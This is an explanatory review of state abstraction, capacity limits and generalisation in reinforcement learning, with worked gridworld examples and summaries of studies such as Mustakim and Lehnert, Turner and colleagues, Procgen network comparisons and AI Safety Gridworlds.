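The last column comes from a gridworld in which the state consists of the agent's coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action raises the counter and always carries a penalty of 1. Another changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. The counter never affects a reward, so the agent can ignore it and still have exact Q-values. The colour affects only the penalty for changing it, and changing it is never the best action, so an agent that needs only the best action and its value can ignore the colour too. The best action depends only on X, although its value also depends on Y.

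An agent that merges all states with the same best action could act perfectly if someone told it the best action for each merged state. But it has to work these actions out from the merged states' values, which can mislead it. Suppose two cells have the same best action, but one is worth 10 and the other 0. Merged with equal weights, they appear to be worth 5. In a third cell, the agent can either take a certain reward of 4 or step into the cell worth 0. It takes the step because it expects 5, and gets nothing. This can't happen if merged states must also have the same best value.

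### Abstractions that outlast a task

An abstraction that preserves only the best action can fail when the reward moves, because the best action depends on where the reward is. Lehnert, Littman and Frank give the example of a three-by-three grid in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*. The agent gets a reward of 1 for stepping from the middle column into the right-hand one. Moving right is the best action, so one abstract state for all nine cells is enough to solve the task. In that state, moving right appears to give a reward of 1/3, because it is rewarded in three of the nine cells, and the other actions appear to give none. Lehnert and colleagues call this kind of abstraction reward-maximising.

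A reward-predictive abstraction has to do more. For every state s and every sequence of actions, the abstract state φ(s) must predict the rewards as well as the state itself does:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_1,\dots,R_t \mid s, a_1,\dots,a_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_1,\dots,R_t \mid \phi(s), a_1,\dots,a_t].$$

An agent needs three abstract states to predict the reward in this grid, one for each column. If it knows its column, it can predict the reward at every step of any route, and knowing its row would not improve the prediction.

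If the reward moves so that the agent earns it by entering the middle column, the best action is to move right from the left column and left from the right column. A single abstract state cannot represent this policy, but three abstract states, one per column, can once the agent has discovered the new reward. The columns still work because the cells within each one remain equivalent, even though their values have changed. If the reward moved to the middle row instead, the columns would fail too. A reward-predictive abstraction therefore carries over only to tasks in which the same states remain equivalent. Lehnert and colleagues compare this to driving a car with the gear stick on the other side, where the driver uses the other arm but the gears still come in the same order.

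Walsh and colleagues make an abstraction less dependent on one task by basing it on several. Their algorithm, GATA, solves a sample of source tasks and identifies which variables matter in each. In the new task, it keeps every variable that mattered in at least one source task. It does not transfer the values, because these often depend on the size of the problem. With enough source tasks, planning in the reduced version of the new task finds the best policy for every kind of abstraction except the one that preserves only the best action.

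GATA may drop a variable that the agent needs if there are few source tasks or the new task is unusual. Narrow training is the extreme case. If the goal of the five-by-five grid is in the top-right corner in every source task, its position never counts as relevant, and even the strictest kind of abstraction will drop it.

### From endless histories to a few states

The ordering shows which merges are safe, but not how many abstract states an agent should have. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) argues that having few abstract states helps an agent generalise to tasks larger or longer than those it trained on.

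In their model, the agent sees only part of its environment, and its state is its history, which is everything it has observed and done in the current episode. Even with a handful of actions and observations, the number of possible histories is infinite. However long the agent trains, it meets only finitely many of them, and if it keeps a separate entry for each, it learns nothing about the rest. If an abstraction maps all histories to a finite set of abstract states, the agent has a chance to learn about every abstract state. The training and test tasks follow the same rules and differ only in where episodes start, but different starts can lead to entirely different histories.

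Mustakim and Lehnert begin with the strictest kind of abstraction, which preserves rewards and transitions, and relax it. In what they call a successor-weighted model reduction, the abstract rewards and transitions only have to be close to the real ones on average. The average gives each pair of state and action a weight equal to how often a policy π visits it, with later visits discounted:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\,P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

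A large mismatch in a rarely visited state matters little. In one example, an agent walks left along a corridor to a reward. Each cell has a different value, so an abstraction that preserves Q-values must keep every cell separate. Mustakim and Lehnert instead merge all the cells before the reward into one.

Suppose the walk takes ten steps, with no discounting for now. The merged state leads to the reward with probability 0.1, but the true probability is 1 in the last cell before the reward and 0 in the other nine. Adding the absolute differences over both possible next states gives a mismatch of 1.8 in the last cell and 0.2 in each of the others, for an average of 0.36. In a corridor of 100 steps, the average falls to 0.04, while the worst mismatch rises to 1.98. A criterion based on the worst case would rule out the merge, whereas one based on the average allows it more readily as the corridor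 gets longer. After the merge, the agent can't tell how far away the reward is, but it can still choose to go left.

However, the weights depend on the policy. If the agent always walked right, it would never reach the reward, and the whole corridor could collapse into a single abstract state. The method is therefore less independent of any one policy than the strictest abstractions are.

### Two sources of loss in the test

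The main theorem limits how much an agent can lose when episodes start in new places. Let π* be the best policy for the test starts, and let π^φ be the policy that is best in the abstract version of the training task. Then

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\pi^{\phi}) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Bigl(\underbrace{\lVert\varepsilon_r^{\phi}\rVert_d + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\lVert\varepsilon_p^{\phi}\rVert_d}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\lVert\varepsilon_r^{\text{OOD}}\rVert_d + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\lVert\varepsilon_p^{\text{OOD}}\rVert_d}_{\text{out-of-distribution estimation error}}\Bigr).$$

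J is the expected return from the test starts, and V_max is the highest return possible. The terms with φ measure how far the abstract rewards (r) and transitions (p) are from the real ones. The terms marked OOD measure how far the abstract rewards and transitions in training are from those in the test. The sum counts each of these terms twice, once weighted by the situations π* visits in the test and once by those π^φ visits. Because the weights come from the test, training data alone is not enough to compute the bound.

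The bound is also loose. In the ten-step corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, the approximation terms for transitions come to about 13, although no return can exceed 10 and the merged agent loses nothing.

Mustakim and Lehnert distinguish four types of error that can lead the agent to choose badly:

| Type | What goes wrong | Usual effect of adding abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The groups are too coarse to express the best policy | Shrinks |
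| 2 | Training is too short to learn enough about every abstract state | Grows |
| 3 | The test leads to abstract states that the agent seldom or never met in training | Grows |
| 4 | An abstract state has different rewards or transitions in the test | Can shrink |

Type 1 is approximation error, and the other three are estimation errors. The agent in the previous section that averaged the values of states A and B made a type 4 error. When B became the more common state, the rewards of the merged state changed, even though A and B themselves had not changed. Keeping A and B separate would have removed the error. Mustakim and Lehnert treat type 4 errors as a separate term that does not vary with the number of abstract states, so their analysis leaves out this benefit of a finer abstraction.

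To show how the number of abstract states matters, they assume that chance decides how often each one occurs. Every possible set of frequencies is equally likely, and the frequencies in training are unrelated to those in the test. If there are n abstract states and the agent samples T of them in training, the share of the test that it can expect to spend in abstract states it has never met is

$$U = \frac{n-1}{T+n-1}.$$

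With 100 training samples, this share is 8% for 10 abstract states, 50% for 100 and 91% for 1,000. Mustakim and Lehnert add an approximation error that falls as the number of abstract states grows. The sum, which is a limit on the agent's loss, follows a U-shaped curve. They plotted this curve from the formula, not from any agent's scores.

### The game of hot and cold

The main experiment uses the children's game in which a player searches for an object and hears only "warm" or "cold". The agent moves up, down, left or right on an endless grid. It never sees its position, only whether each move has brought it closer to the goal (warm) or farther away (cold). To find the goal in nearly the shortest time, it needs to know only which of eight directions to move in, not how far away the goal is.

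The agent remembers its last k moves and what it observed after each, and it treats all histories that end in the same k steps as one abstract state. Each step is one of four moves followed by one of two observations, so there are up to 8ᵏ abstract states. The maximum is 64 for two steps, 4,096 for four and more than 16 million for eight.

Training episodes started within three steps of the goal. Mustakim and Lehnert worked through all the training starts and possible sequences of moves, and counted how often each move was the best one after a given k-step memory, rather than having the agent learn by trial and error. In the test, the agent chose moves with probabilities proportional to these counts, and moved at random if its current memory did not appear in them. The researchers placed it five times in each cell 50 steps from the goal and counted the moves that were not optimal.

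The agent made the fewest mistakes with a memory of about four steps. With one or two steps, it had too little information, which is a type 1 error. For example, an agent with a one-step memory that has just moved up and observed "cold" can rule out a goal above it, but it has lost the information about whether the goal is to the left or the right.

With memories longer than four steps, the agent still made few mistakes when its memory was in the list, but the memory was missing from the list more and more often. An agent that starts within three steps of the goal can make at most three warm moves in a row, unless it first wanders away. One that starts 50 steps out can make dozens, so a long memory records a run that never occurred in training. This is a type 3 error, and it can persist because each random move adds another odd step to the memory.

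When the agent was tested from the starting positions used in training, its mistakes fell to about two. It can hardly do better, since it needs two moves to find out which way to go. From positions farther out, it made more mistakes, but the number did not grow in proportion to the distance.

A second example, the sign chain, shows an abstraction that works at any distance. The agent starts in a corridor with the goal in the middle. Its first observation is an arrow pointing towards the goal, and every later observation is blank. In training, it starts at one of two places near the goal, one on each side, and in the test it starts farther out. It needs only three abstract states to take the shortest route from any distance: it saw a left arrow, it saw a right arrow, or it has reached the goal. An agent that distinguishes every history soon does no better than moving at random, because after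 five or ten steps its history is longer than any in training.

### How far the argument goes

In the sign chain, which distinctions an agent makes matters more than how many. An agent that remembered only its latest observation would have about as many abstract states as one that remembered only its first, but after one step it would not know which way to go. Mustakim and Lehnert also point out that if every training episode started on the same side of the goal, the agent would never learn what the other arrow meant. It would fail when it started on the other side, even with the ideal three abstract states.

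Both cases conflict with the formula for U, which treats training and test as unrelated draws. When training covers both sides of the sign chain, the agent meets no new abstract states in the test, so the true share is zero. When training covers only one side, every test on the other side starts in an abstract state the agent has never met. The formula gives an average over all possible pairs of tasks, but people usually want an agent to transfer between tasks with something in common.

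The falling side of the curve has a gap in its proof. In the final formula, the approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᵐ, where m is the number of actions. But the lemma behind it gives a rate of only 1/n^(1/m) for rewards. With four actions and 16 abstract states, the first expression is about 0.000015 and the second is 0.5. For transitions, the lemma gives

$$n^{-1/(nm)},$$

which approaches 1 as n grows. With four actions, it never falls below 0.91. Splitting groups does allow an agent to express at least as good a policy as before, so there is good reason to expect the curve to fall at first. But the proof does not establish how fast, and so it cannot say where the lowest point lies.

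Mustakim and Lehnert also suggest that an agent needs a small set of abstract states to generalise to larger tasks. An upper limit on the loss cannot show this, because an agent may do far better than the limit. Their limit also assumes that the agent's predictions are arbitrary in any abstract state it has not met. This is true of a lookup table, but a neural network gives related answers to related inputs, which may help or hurt. They suggest too that using fewer abstract states could achieve robust generalisation where larger models do not. They mention language models here, but neither of their examples involves a neural network.

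Even for a lookup table, much of the damage from a long memory comes from the rule that the agent moves at random when its memory is not in the list. The agent could instead look up its last eight steps, then the last seven, then the last six, until it found a match. It would then use its long memory near the goal and a shorter one far away. The Pac-Man agent of Tamassia and colleagues did something similar when it chose between detailed and coarse groups. Mustakim and Lehnert did not test this method, but it suggests that long memories did poorly in their game because of a fixable flaw in the agent, not an unavoidable trade-off.

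Mustakim and Lehnert's approach also requires someone to know the right abstraction already. They chose their abstractions by hand, found the best memory length from the test results, and left learning an abstraction to future work. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, sets three requirements for an abstraction: it should still allow nearly optimal behaviour, an agent should be able to learn it efficiently, and it should shorten planning or learning.

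### Learning what to ignore

Trying out every possible abstraction is feasible only in tiny environments. There are 21,147 ways to divide nine cells into groups, and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to divide 25. Lehnert and colleagues did list all the possibilities in some of their simulations. In others, the agent learned an abstraction from the transitions it observed, with the help of successor features:

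$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s_1) + \gamma\,\phi(s_2) + \gamma^2\phi(s_3) + \cdots \mid s_1 = s,\ a_1 = a\right].$$

These add up the abstract states that the agent will pass through, each written as a list of numbers. Later states count for less, so the total also reflects their order. The agent can therefore distinguish a state that leads to a reward and then a penalty from one that leads to them in the reverse order.

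Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020), in *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*, learned a version of the loosest kind, which groups states by their best actions. One of their environments is Puddle World, where the agent moves through a continuous space to a goal in one of four corners. They trained an abstraction on three of the corners and tested it on the fourth. A neural network gives each position s a probability φ(c|s) of belonging to each abstract state c. Training adjusts the network to maximise

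$$\sum_{k}\sum_{(s,a)} \log \sum_{c} \phi(c \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid c, k),$$

where the pairs (s,a) come from an agent that already performs well in task k, and π(a|c,k) is the probability of action a in abstract state c in that task. The network scores well if positions in the same group call for the same action in each of the training tasks. Using several tasks makes the groups less dependent on any one goal.

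In the fourth task, ordinary tabular Q-learning learned efficiently using these groups, although a table cannot handle continuous positions by itself. According to the ordering, Q-learning can settle on a bad policy with abstractions of this kind, but Asadi and colleagues did not see this happen in their experiments. They also proved a limit on the loss from using the learned groups. The limit depends on how well the abstraction fits the training data, how much data there is and how flexible the network is. It assumes that new positions come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover a new goal.

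### Predicting what each action would bring about

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) reports research from 2018 to 2021 on abstractions that apply across tasks from the start. It describes each task by its outcomes, which are events that can affect the reward, such as stepping on a red tile or picking up wood. Tasks in the same family share the same possible outcomes but can reward them differently.

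For every state, the abstraction lists the outcomes that each possible sequence of k actions would produce. The agent treats two states as the same if their lists match, even if they belong to different grids. If k has no limit, the best abstract policy from one task is also best in all the matching states of another, as long as both tasks give the same rewards for the same outcomes and an agent loses nothing by planning its actions in advance. Deterministic tasks meet the last condition. In tasks with randomness, two states can have the same expected outcomes for every fixed plan, while in one of them the agent can see the result of a random event and react to it. In the paper's example, reacting raises the best possible return from 1 to 2, and a policy copied from the other state may not achieve the higher return.

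A coarser abstraction finds more matches between tasks, but it may merge states that need different actions. Vereecken and colleagues generated all 660 tasks that fit on a grid of six cells, with one goal and up to two obstacles. These tasks had 2,544 states in total. Listing the outcomes of six-step sequences reduced them to 370 abstract states, and nine-step sequences gave the same 370. Three-step sequences gave only 217, but these no longer guarantee the best policy. Many of the merges were trivial, because tasks that differed only in the agent's starting cell counted separately.

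They then tested the abstraction in Craftworld, where an agent on a four-by-four grid gathers wood and stone, makes a handle and a head, and combines them into a hammer. A learning algorithm extracted skills, short routines that take only the predicted outcomes as input, from successful runs on 99 tasks. The agent could then use these skills while learning the hundredth task. Skills sped up its learning at every k from 1 to 4, and k = 3 worked best.

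The decline at k = 4 looks like the one in the game of hot and cold, but the likely cause is different. Vereecken and colleagues think the more detailed lists created more distinct states than the recorded runs could cover, which would be mainly a type 2 error. If so, more runs might have made k = 4 the better choice. In the game of hot and cold, the researchers had already covered all the training starts, so repeating them would have added nothing. In both domains of the skill study, the researchers supplied the correct outcomes, so the agent did not have to learn to predict them.

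Their experiment in Lightworld, where an agent crosses a series of rooms with keys, locks and doors, comes closest to testing generalisation across scales. In tasks with three to five rooms, skills learned in two-room tasks worked almost as well as skills learned in tasks of the same size. In a separate comparison, where both kinds of skill came from tasks with any number of rooms, skills based on predicted outcomes beat skills based on sensors that earlier researchers had designed by hand for Lightworld. Unlike the agent in the game of hot and cold, the Lightworld agent still had to learn each new task, though its skills gave it a head start.

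The Lightworld agent used two levels of detail. Its skills used the coarse view, while the policy that decided when to use them still distinguished every state. A drawback of the skills was that they gave the agent more actions to choose from. They did not speed up learning in tasks with only two rooms, but they helped as the number of rooms grew.

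## Does limited capacity force an agent to specialise?

An agent may have a coarse view of its environment because its designer chose one, or because its internal state can carry only so much information. If that is too little for all its tasks, its performance has to suffer on at least some of them. It may drop some tasks entirely or do somewhat worse at all of them.

Turner, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence*, begin with an agent that moves left or right along a corridor, where two cells each hold a reward it can collect once. If both rewards are to its right, it can collect them by always moving right, without knowing where it is. If they are on opposite sides, it has to turn round after collecting the first, so it needs one bit of information to tell when to move right and when to move left. Without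 that bit, it can only move towards one reward by moving away from the other.

A trade-off therefore needs two things: tasks that call for different actions, and an agent without enough capacity to tell them apart.

### Capacity as a number of bits

Turner and colleagues use rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that covers lossy compression. The rate is the number of bits the compressed version keeps, and the distortion is the damage done by what it leaves out. Here the agent compresses the real state S into an internal state S̃. Its capacity R is an upper limit on the mutual information I(S; S̃), the average number of bits the internal state contains about the real one.

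Distortion measures how far the agent's behaviour is from that of an optimal policy π*. The distortion-rate function gives the lowest average distortion possible at each capacity:

$$D(R) = \min_{\phi:\; I(S;\tilde S)\,\le\, R} \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid S)\,\|\,\pi^{\phi}(\cdot\mid \tilde S)\bigr)\right].$$

The encoding φ maps each real state to an internal state, possibly at random, and the policy π^φ acts on the internal states. The average covers the states that the optimal policy visits. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If only one action is right in a state and the agent takes it with probability p, the divergence is log₂(1/p) bits. That is 0 if the agent always takes the right action, 1 if it does so half the time, and infinite if it never does.

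Suppose the goal is one step above the agent or one step below it, with equal odds. With one bit, the agent can always know where the goal is, so D(1) = 0. With no bits, the best it can do is toss a coin, so D(0) = 1. With half a bit, it could know the answer in half the episodes and toss a coin in the rest, which gives a distortion of 0.5.

Turner and colleagues define the complexity of a task, R*, as the smallest capacity at which the distortion is zero. When the goal is equally likely to be above or below, R* is 1 bit. When the goal is above in 70% of episodes, R* falls to 0.88 bits because the goal's position is easier to guess.

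R* can overstate the capacity an agent needs, because it depends on which optimal policy the agent has to copy. Suppose the agent starts in the centre of a three-by-three grid and the goal is in the top-left or top-right corner. A policy that picks at random between equally short routes takes about 2.25 bits to copy, if both moves count equally. A policy that always moves up first takes 1.5 bits and reaches the goal just as fast.

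A theorem connects distortion to reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and D(R) uses natural logarithms, the compressed policy's return falls short of the best possible one by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{D(R)}}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof first bounds how much two policies can differ in the states they visit when their actions differ slightly, and then converts differences in actions into divergence. The resulting bound is loose: with a discount factor of 0.9, it drops below the highest possible return, 10, only if the distortion is under 0.02, or about 0.03 bits. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can become meaningless at low capacity and suggest another version for that case. At this discount factor the other version doesn't help, because it is still above 89 wherever it is the lower of the two.

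### Specialising or hedging

Turner and colleagues applied the theory to a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the centre, and the goal in each episode is in one of two surrounding cells. The state includes the agent's cell and which of the two goals is active. There are six ways to place the two goals, not counting rotations and reflections. For each placement, the goals were either equally likely or had odds of 70 to 30. The researchers calculated the best encoding at several capacities, so the agents did not have to learn anything.

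With enough capacity, the agents went straight to either goal. With less, their behaviour depended on how the goals were arranged. When one goal was in a corner and the other was next to it, in the middle of a side, the agents favoured the closer goal, and favoured it more strongly if it was also the more frequent one. When the goals were equally easy to reach and equally likely, the agents moved towards each with probability one half. When the goals were in opposite corners, the most complex arrangement, agents with little capacity moved almost at random. Limited capacity therefore made agents specialise only when one goal was a better choice than the other.

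The choice of distortion measure also encourages hedging. Distortion is infinite if the agent never takes an action that the optimal policy sometimes takes, so the measure rules out complete specialisation whenever both goals occur. An agent that maximises reward may behave differently. The table shows returns for an agent with no information about its state, assuming goals directly above and below the centre and a discount factor of 0.9.

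| Policy | One move, even odds | One move, 70 to 30 | Unlimited moves, even odds | Unlimited moves, 70 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go towards the likelier goal | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Choose each direction as often as it is right | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

If the agent has only one move, hedging never helps, and it hurts when the odds are uneven. If the agent can keep trying, hedging helps even when the odds are 70 to 30, as it did for the memoryless agent in the maze with two possible exits. So the hedging in Turner and colleagues' grid is not just a product of their measure, but it would not carry over to tasks where the agent gets a single attempt.

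Other models of limited capacity count reward directly. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (Arumugam, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that balances expected reward against the bits of information it uses. With one move and uneven odds, such an agent could specialise completely. Preliminary work from Charley Wu's laboratory (2023) distinguishes limits on what the agent represents from limits on the complexity of its policy, and finds that the two affect learning differently and are not interchangeable.

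### Why the loss becomes steep

Distortion rose as capacity fell in all six arrangements, and it rose faster at low capacity. An agent with limited capacity first merges states that require similar actions, which adds little distortion. When no such states are left to merge, it has to group states that require conflicting actions, which adds more.

When the goals are in corners, an agent can treat different cells alike and lose only a little speed. With a single bit, it can remember which corner holds the goal. If the goal is top-left, the agent moves up or left at random, whatever cell it is in. It sometimes bumps into a wall, so it takes three moves on average to reach the goal instead of two.

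One bit is enough for perfect play when the goals are directly above and below, but with any less information the agent confuses up with down. Turner and colleagues found that an agent with very little capacity did worse on this task than with goals in two neighbouring corners, although the neighbouring corners are the more complex task. At the first move, confusing the two neighbouring corners adds only half a bit of distortion, because moving up is right for both, while confusing above with below adds a whole bit.

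Turner and colleagues therefore use the slope of D(R) to measure how severely tasks trade off against each other. The theory already predicts some steepening, because no distortion-rate function can become less steep as capacity falls. The informative features are where the curve becomes steep and how steep it gets, which depend on how much the tasks have in common.

### How much detail a task needs

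A capacity limit has no effect until it falls below what the task requires, which can be far less than the capacity needed to represent the full state. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, measured this in three larger environments: Four Rooms, a navigation task; Taxi, where the agent picks up and drops off a passenger; and DoorKey, where the agent needs a key to open a door on the way to the goal.

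Rosas's method compresses pairs of states and actions. It starts with a coarse abstraction, lets the agent plan with it, and refines it once the error from incomplete planning is as small as the error from the abstraction. Distortion measures differences in rewards and next states, not in the policy. Rosas converts the number of bits kept to a number of pairs by raising 2 to that number, so 9 bits count as 512 pairs.

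| Environment | State-action pairs | Share kept when merging only exactly equivalent pairs | Share kept by Rosas's method at optimal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20% | 13% |

Rosas's method keeps less information than exact merging does because it does not have to preserve every value. Most of the savings in Four Rooms came from merging states, while most in Taxi came from merging actions, since picking up and dropping off matter in only a few situations. Performance was also most sensitive to abstraction in Taxi, where the coarsest abstractions performed badly.

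In a further test, the agent had to keep a ring of N computers running, and each computer was more likely to fail if its neighbours were down. The ring had 2ᴺ possible states. As N grew, the share of information the agent needed to reach 99% of the best performance fell, because it mostly needed to know about local groups of failures.

### Known tasks and unseen ones

Turner and colleagues found that less capacity can only hurt, whereas Mustakim and Lehnert found that a shorter memory helped an agent find goals much farther away than in training. The two results concern different problems. In Turner and colleagues' grid, the agent faces only tasks it already knows, and the encoding is the best one for those tasks. Extra capacity cannot hurt there because the agent can leave it unused, so D(R) measures only approximation error. Mustakim and Lehnert's agent had to act in situations missing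 from its training, so it also faced estimation error.

Suppose the goal is above or below the agent, as before, but each episode also has one of 16 wallpapers. The agent trains with four of them.

| What the agent keeps | Bits | Known wallpapers | New wallpapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Guesses | Guesses |
| Which goal is active | 1 | Perfect | Perfect |
| Goal and wallpaper, with a separate table entry for each combination | 5 | Perfect | Guesses |

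Reducing the agent's capacity from five bits to one produces the gain that Mustakim and Lehnert describe, without lowering training performance. The loss that Turner and colleagues describe occurs when the last bit is removed. In this example, the agent has to trade one task off against another only when it has less than one bit, and it fails to generalise only when it has more than one.

Clauw, Polani and Catenacci Volpi (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for agents that learn a compressed representation. They define excess information as information in the representation that does not help predict the policy, and show that the amount of excess information sets a limit on the generalisation error. In the example, the wallpaper accounts for four bits of excess.

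A tight limit removes useless details, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps the right bit. If the goal was above whenever the wallpaper was red or blue, and below whenever it was green or yellow, a bit about the wallpaper would work as well in training as a bit about the goal, so the agent could keep that shortcut instead.

### Larger networks that generalise better

Early comparisons in procedurally generated games seemed to show that large networks generalise better than small ones, though one might expect the reverse if making fewer distinctions helps an agent generalise.

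*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) compares two networks trained on the game CoinRun: the three-layer convolutional network from the original DQN work and the 15-layer network from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Three layers, training | Three layers, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
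|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The three-layer network and IMPALA performed equally well with 100 training levels. With 500 or more, IMPALA did better on both training and new levels, so the three-layer network had not given up generality for a higher training score. The three-layer network's training score fell as the number of levels rose, which suggests it lacked capacity.

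The standard three-layer network has about 600,000 parameters at this image size, nearly as many as the IMPALA network, which has 626,256 according to *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025). The comparison therefore mostly tested depth and design, not a shortage of parameters. Training was also the same length regardless of the number of levels, so the three-layer network may have learned too slowly.

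Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence on size in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They kept the IMPALA design and multiplied the number of filters in each layer by 1, 2 or 4. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Across the 16 Procgen games, the wider networks learned faster and, after training on 500 levels, scored higher on new ones. The three-layer network almost completely failed to train.

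### Parameters and distinctions

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how many situations a network distinguishes. Parameters store what the agent has learned about all situations, whereas capacity in Turner and colleagues' sense concerns what the agent registers about its current one. The three-by-three grid with two possible goals has 18 states, so identifying the current state takes at most 4.2 bits. The whole policy contains more information. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) proves that, if all possible transition rules were equally likely beforehand, an optimal deterministic policy for n states and m actions reveals exactly n log m bits about its environment, or 36 bits for 18 states and four actions.

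Even small networks can hold far more bits about the current state than they need to choose an action. The IMPALA network summarises each image in 256 numbers. At 32 bits each, these could hold 8,192 bits, while specifying one of Procgen's 15 actions takes at most 3.9 bits. A larger network has more ways to compute its summary of the image, and it may use them to find features that work across many levels, without having to keep more details about each one.

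The IMPALA network's last convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each filter, showing where in the image the filter responded, and the usual design passes on every value. Trumpp and colleagues' version, Impoola, passes on only each filter's average, which discards most of the information about position. With twice the original number of filters, this reduces the values passed on from 4,096 to 64 and the network's parameters from 1,441,680 to 409,488.

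The smaller network did better on new levels and at least as well in training, so discarding positions did not hurt performance overall. It still did better when training drew on unlimited levels, where one might expect a larger network to have the advantage. Among the largest networks tested, Impoola scored 17% higher on new levels with 35% fewer parameters.

To check what had changed, the researchers shifted the characters in images from the game BigFish. The original network's action probabilities changed substantially, while Impoola's stayed fairly stable. But position can be useful, as in CoinRun and Ninja, where the view is centred on the agent, so an object's place in the image shows where it is relative to the agent. The original network did better in these two games on the easy setting, especially early in training. On the hard setting, Impoola ended up ahead.

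Newer results show that size and compression can help together. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) tested both designs at three widths and five image resolutions. Impoola's best score on new levels was 0.674, compared with 0.527 for the original design, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is optimal. Both scores came from the widest networks, Impoola's at the highest resolution, 112 by 112 pixels, and the original design's at 80 by 80.

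Raising the resolution adds no parameters to Impoola, but it lets the network pick up details that are lost in a blurry image, such as which way a small fish is facing. The gains were largest in games with small or distant objects. Generalisation improved both when the network discarded positions and when it received finer detail, so the result depends on whether the network's distinctions help the agent choose its actions, rather than on how many it makes.

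These experiments do not isolate compression as the cause. Averaging also changes how the network trains, and the original network had more inactive units at higher resolutions. Shrinking its oversized final layer in other ways also helped.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) separate parameters from retained information more cleanly in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*. They left a language model unchanged and replaced the full history of its episode with a short summary. A small program updates the summary after every step, using only the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. The researchers searched for programs that shortened the model's input without lowering its success rate by more than a set margin.

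The summaries cut the average input by up to 71% in a set of text-based household tasks and up to 57% in a set of text-based science experiments. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, which could be due to chance. The model had the same parameters throughout, so it had not needed the omitted information for these tasks.

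## How is the trade-off measured in gridworlds?

To measure how much generality reduces performance in an environment, a researcher needs the specialist's score, the generalist's score and the best score any agent could get there. A computer can calculate the best possible score in a gridworld, but nobody knows it in most other environments.

### Exact scores and single changes

The calculation gives every state s a value V(s), starting from any numbers, and then updates all the values repeatedly:

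$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

P(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s', and R is the reward for that step. If gamma is below 1, the values converge to the best possible returns. Computing them for a grid of a few hundred cells takes a fraction of a second.

In a very small grid, a program can check whether a trade-off exists by scoring every fixed policy in two environments and finding the Pareto frontier. If the agent chooses among four moves in each of nine cells, there are 4⁹, or 262,144, such policies. If one policy scores highest in both environments, there is no trade-off, and an agent that does badly in either has failed to learn that policy.

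A gridworld also lets a researcher change one thing and keep the rest the same. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) chose grids partly because few other factors could explain a result there. They also argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple setting is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. An algorithm that behaves safely in a grid may still behave unsafely in a complicated setting, so a good score in a grid is weaker evidence than a bad one.

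### What the main suites change

*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes an environment that tests how agents handle a change of layout. The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, losing 1 point on every step and gaining 50 at the goal. Training always uses the same map, and the test moves the bridge up or down by one cell. Leike and colleagues trained two deep learning agents for a million steps each: Rainbow, an extension of DQN, and A2C, a policy-gradient method. On the shifted maps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C averaged −78.5. The agents sometimes ran straight at the lava. In other episodes they bumped into the same wall for all 100 steps and lost 100 points.

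An agent can pass this test by looking where the lava is, which loses it no points in training. It can also learn a route that stays as far as possible from where the lava was in training, but it loses one point for each extra step. The detour is a reasonable trade-off only if the agent cannot see the lava. Researchers still use the suite. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent observes only its own coordinates, so it cannot directly observe a change of layout.

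MiniGrid is a larger collection of tasks, such as crossing a river of lava or fetching a key to open a door. *BabyAI* (2018) describes its building blocks, which include walls, doors, keys, balls and boxes, and notes that room size is often adjustable. Most tasks generate a new room for every episode, according to *Rank the Episodes* (2021). In FourRooms, for example, the agent and the goal both start in random places (*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments*, 2025). The layout and positions vary between episodes, but the effects of actions and objects stay the same.

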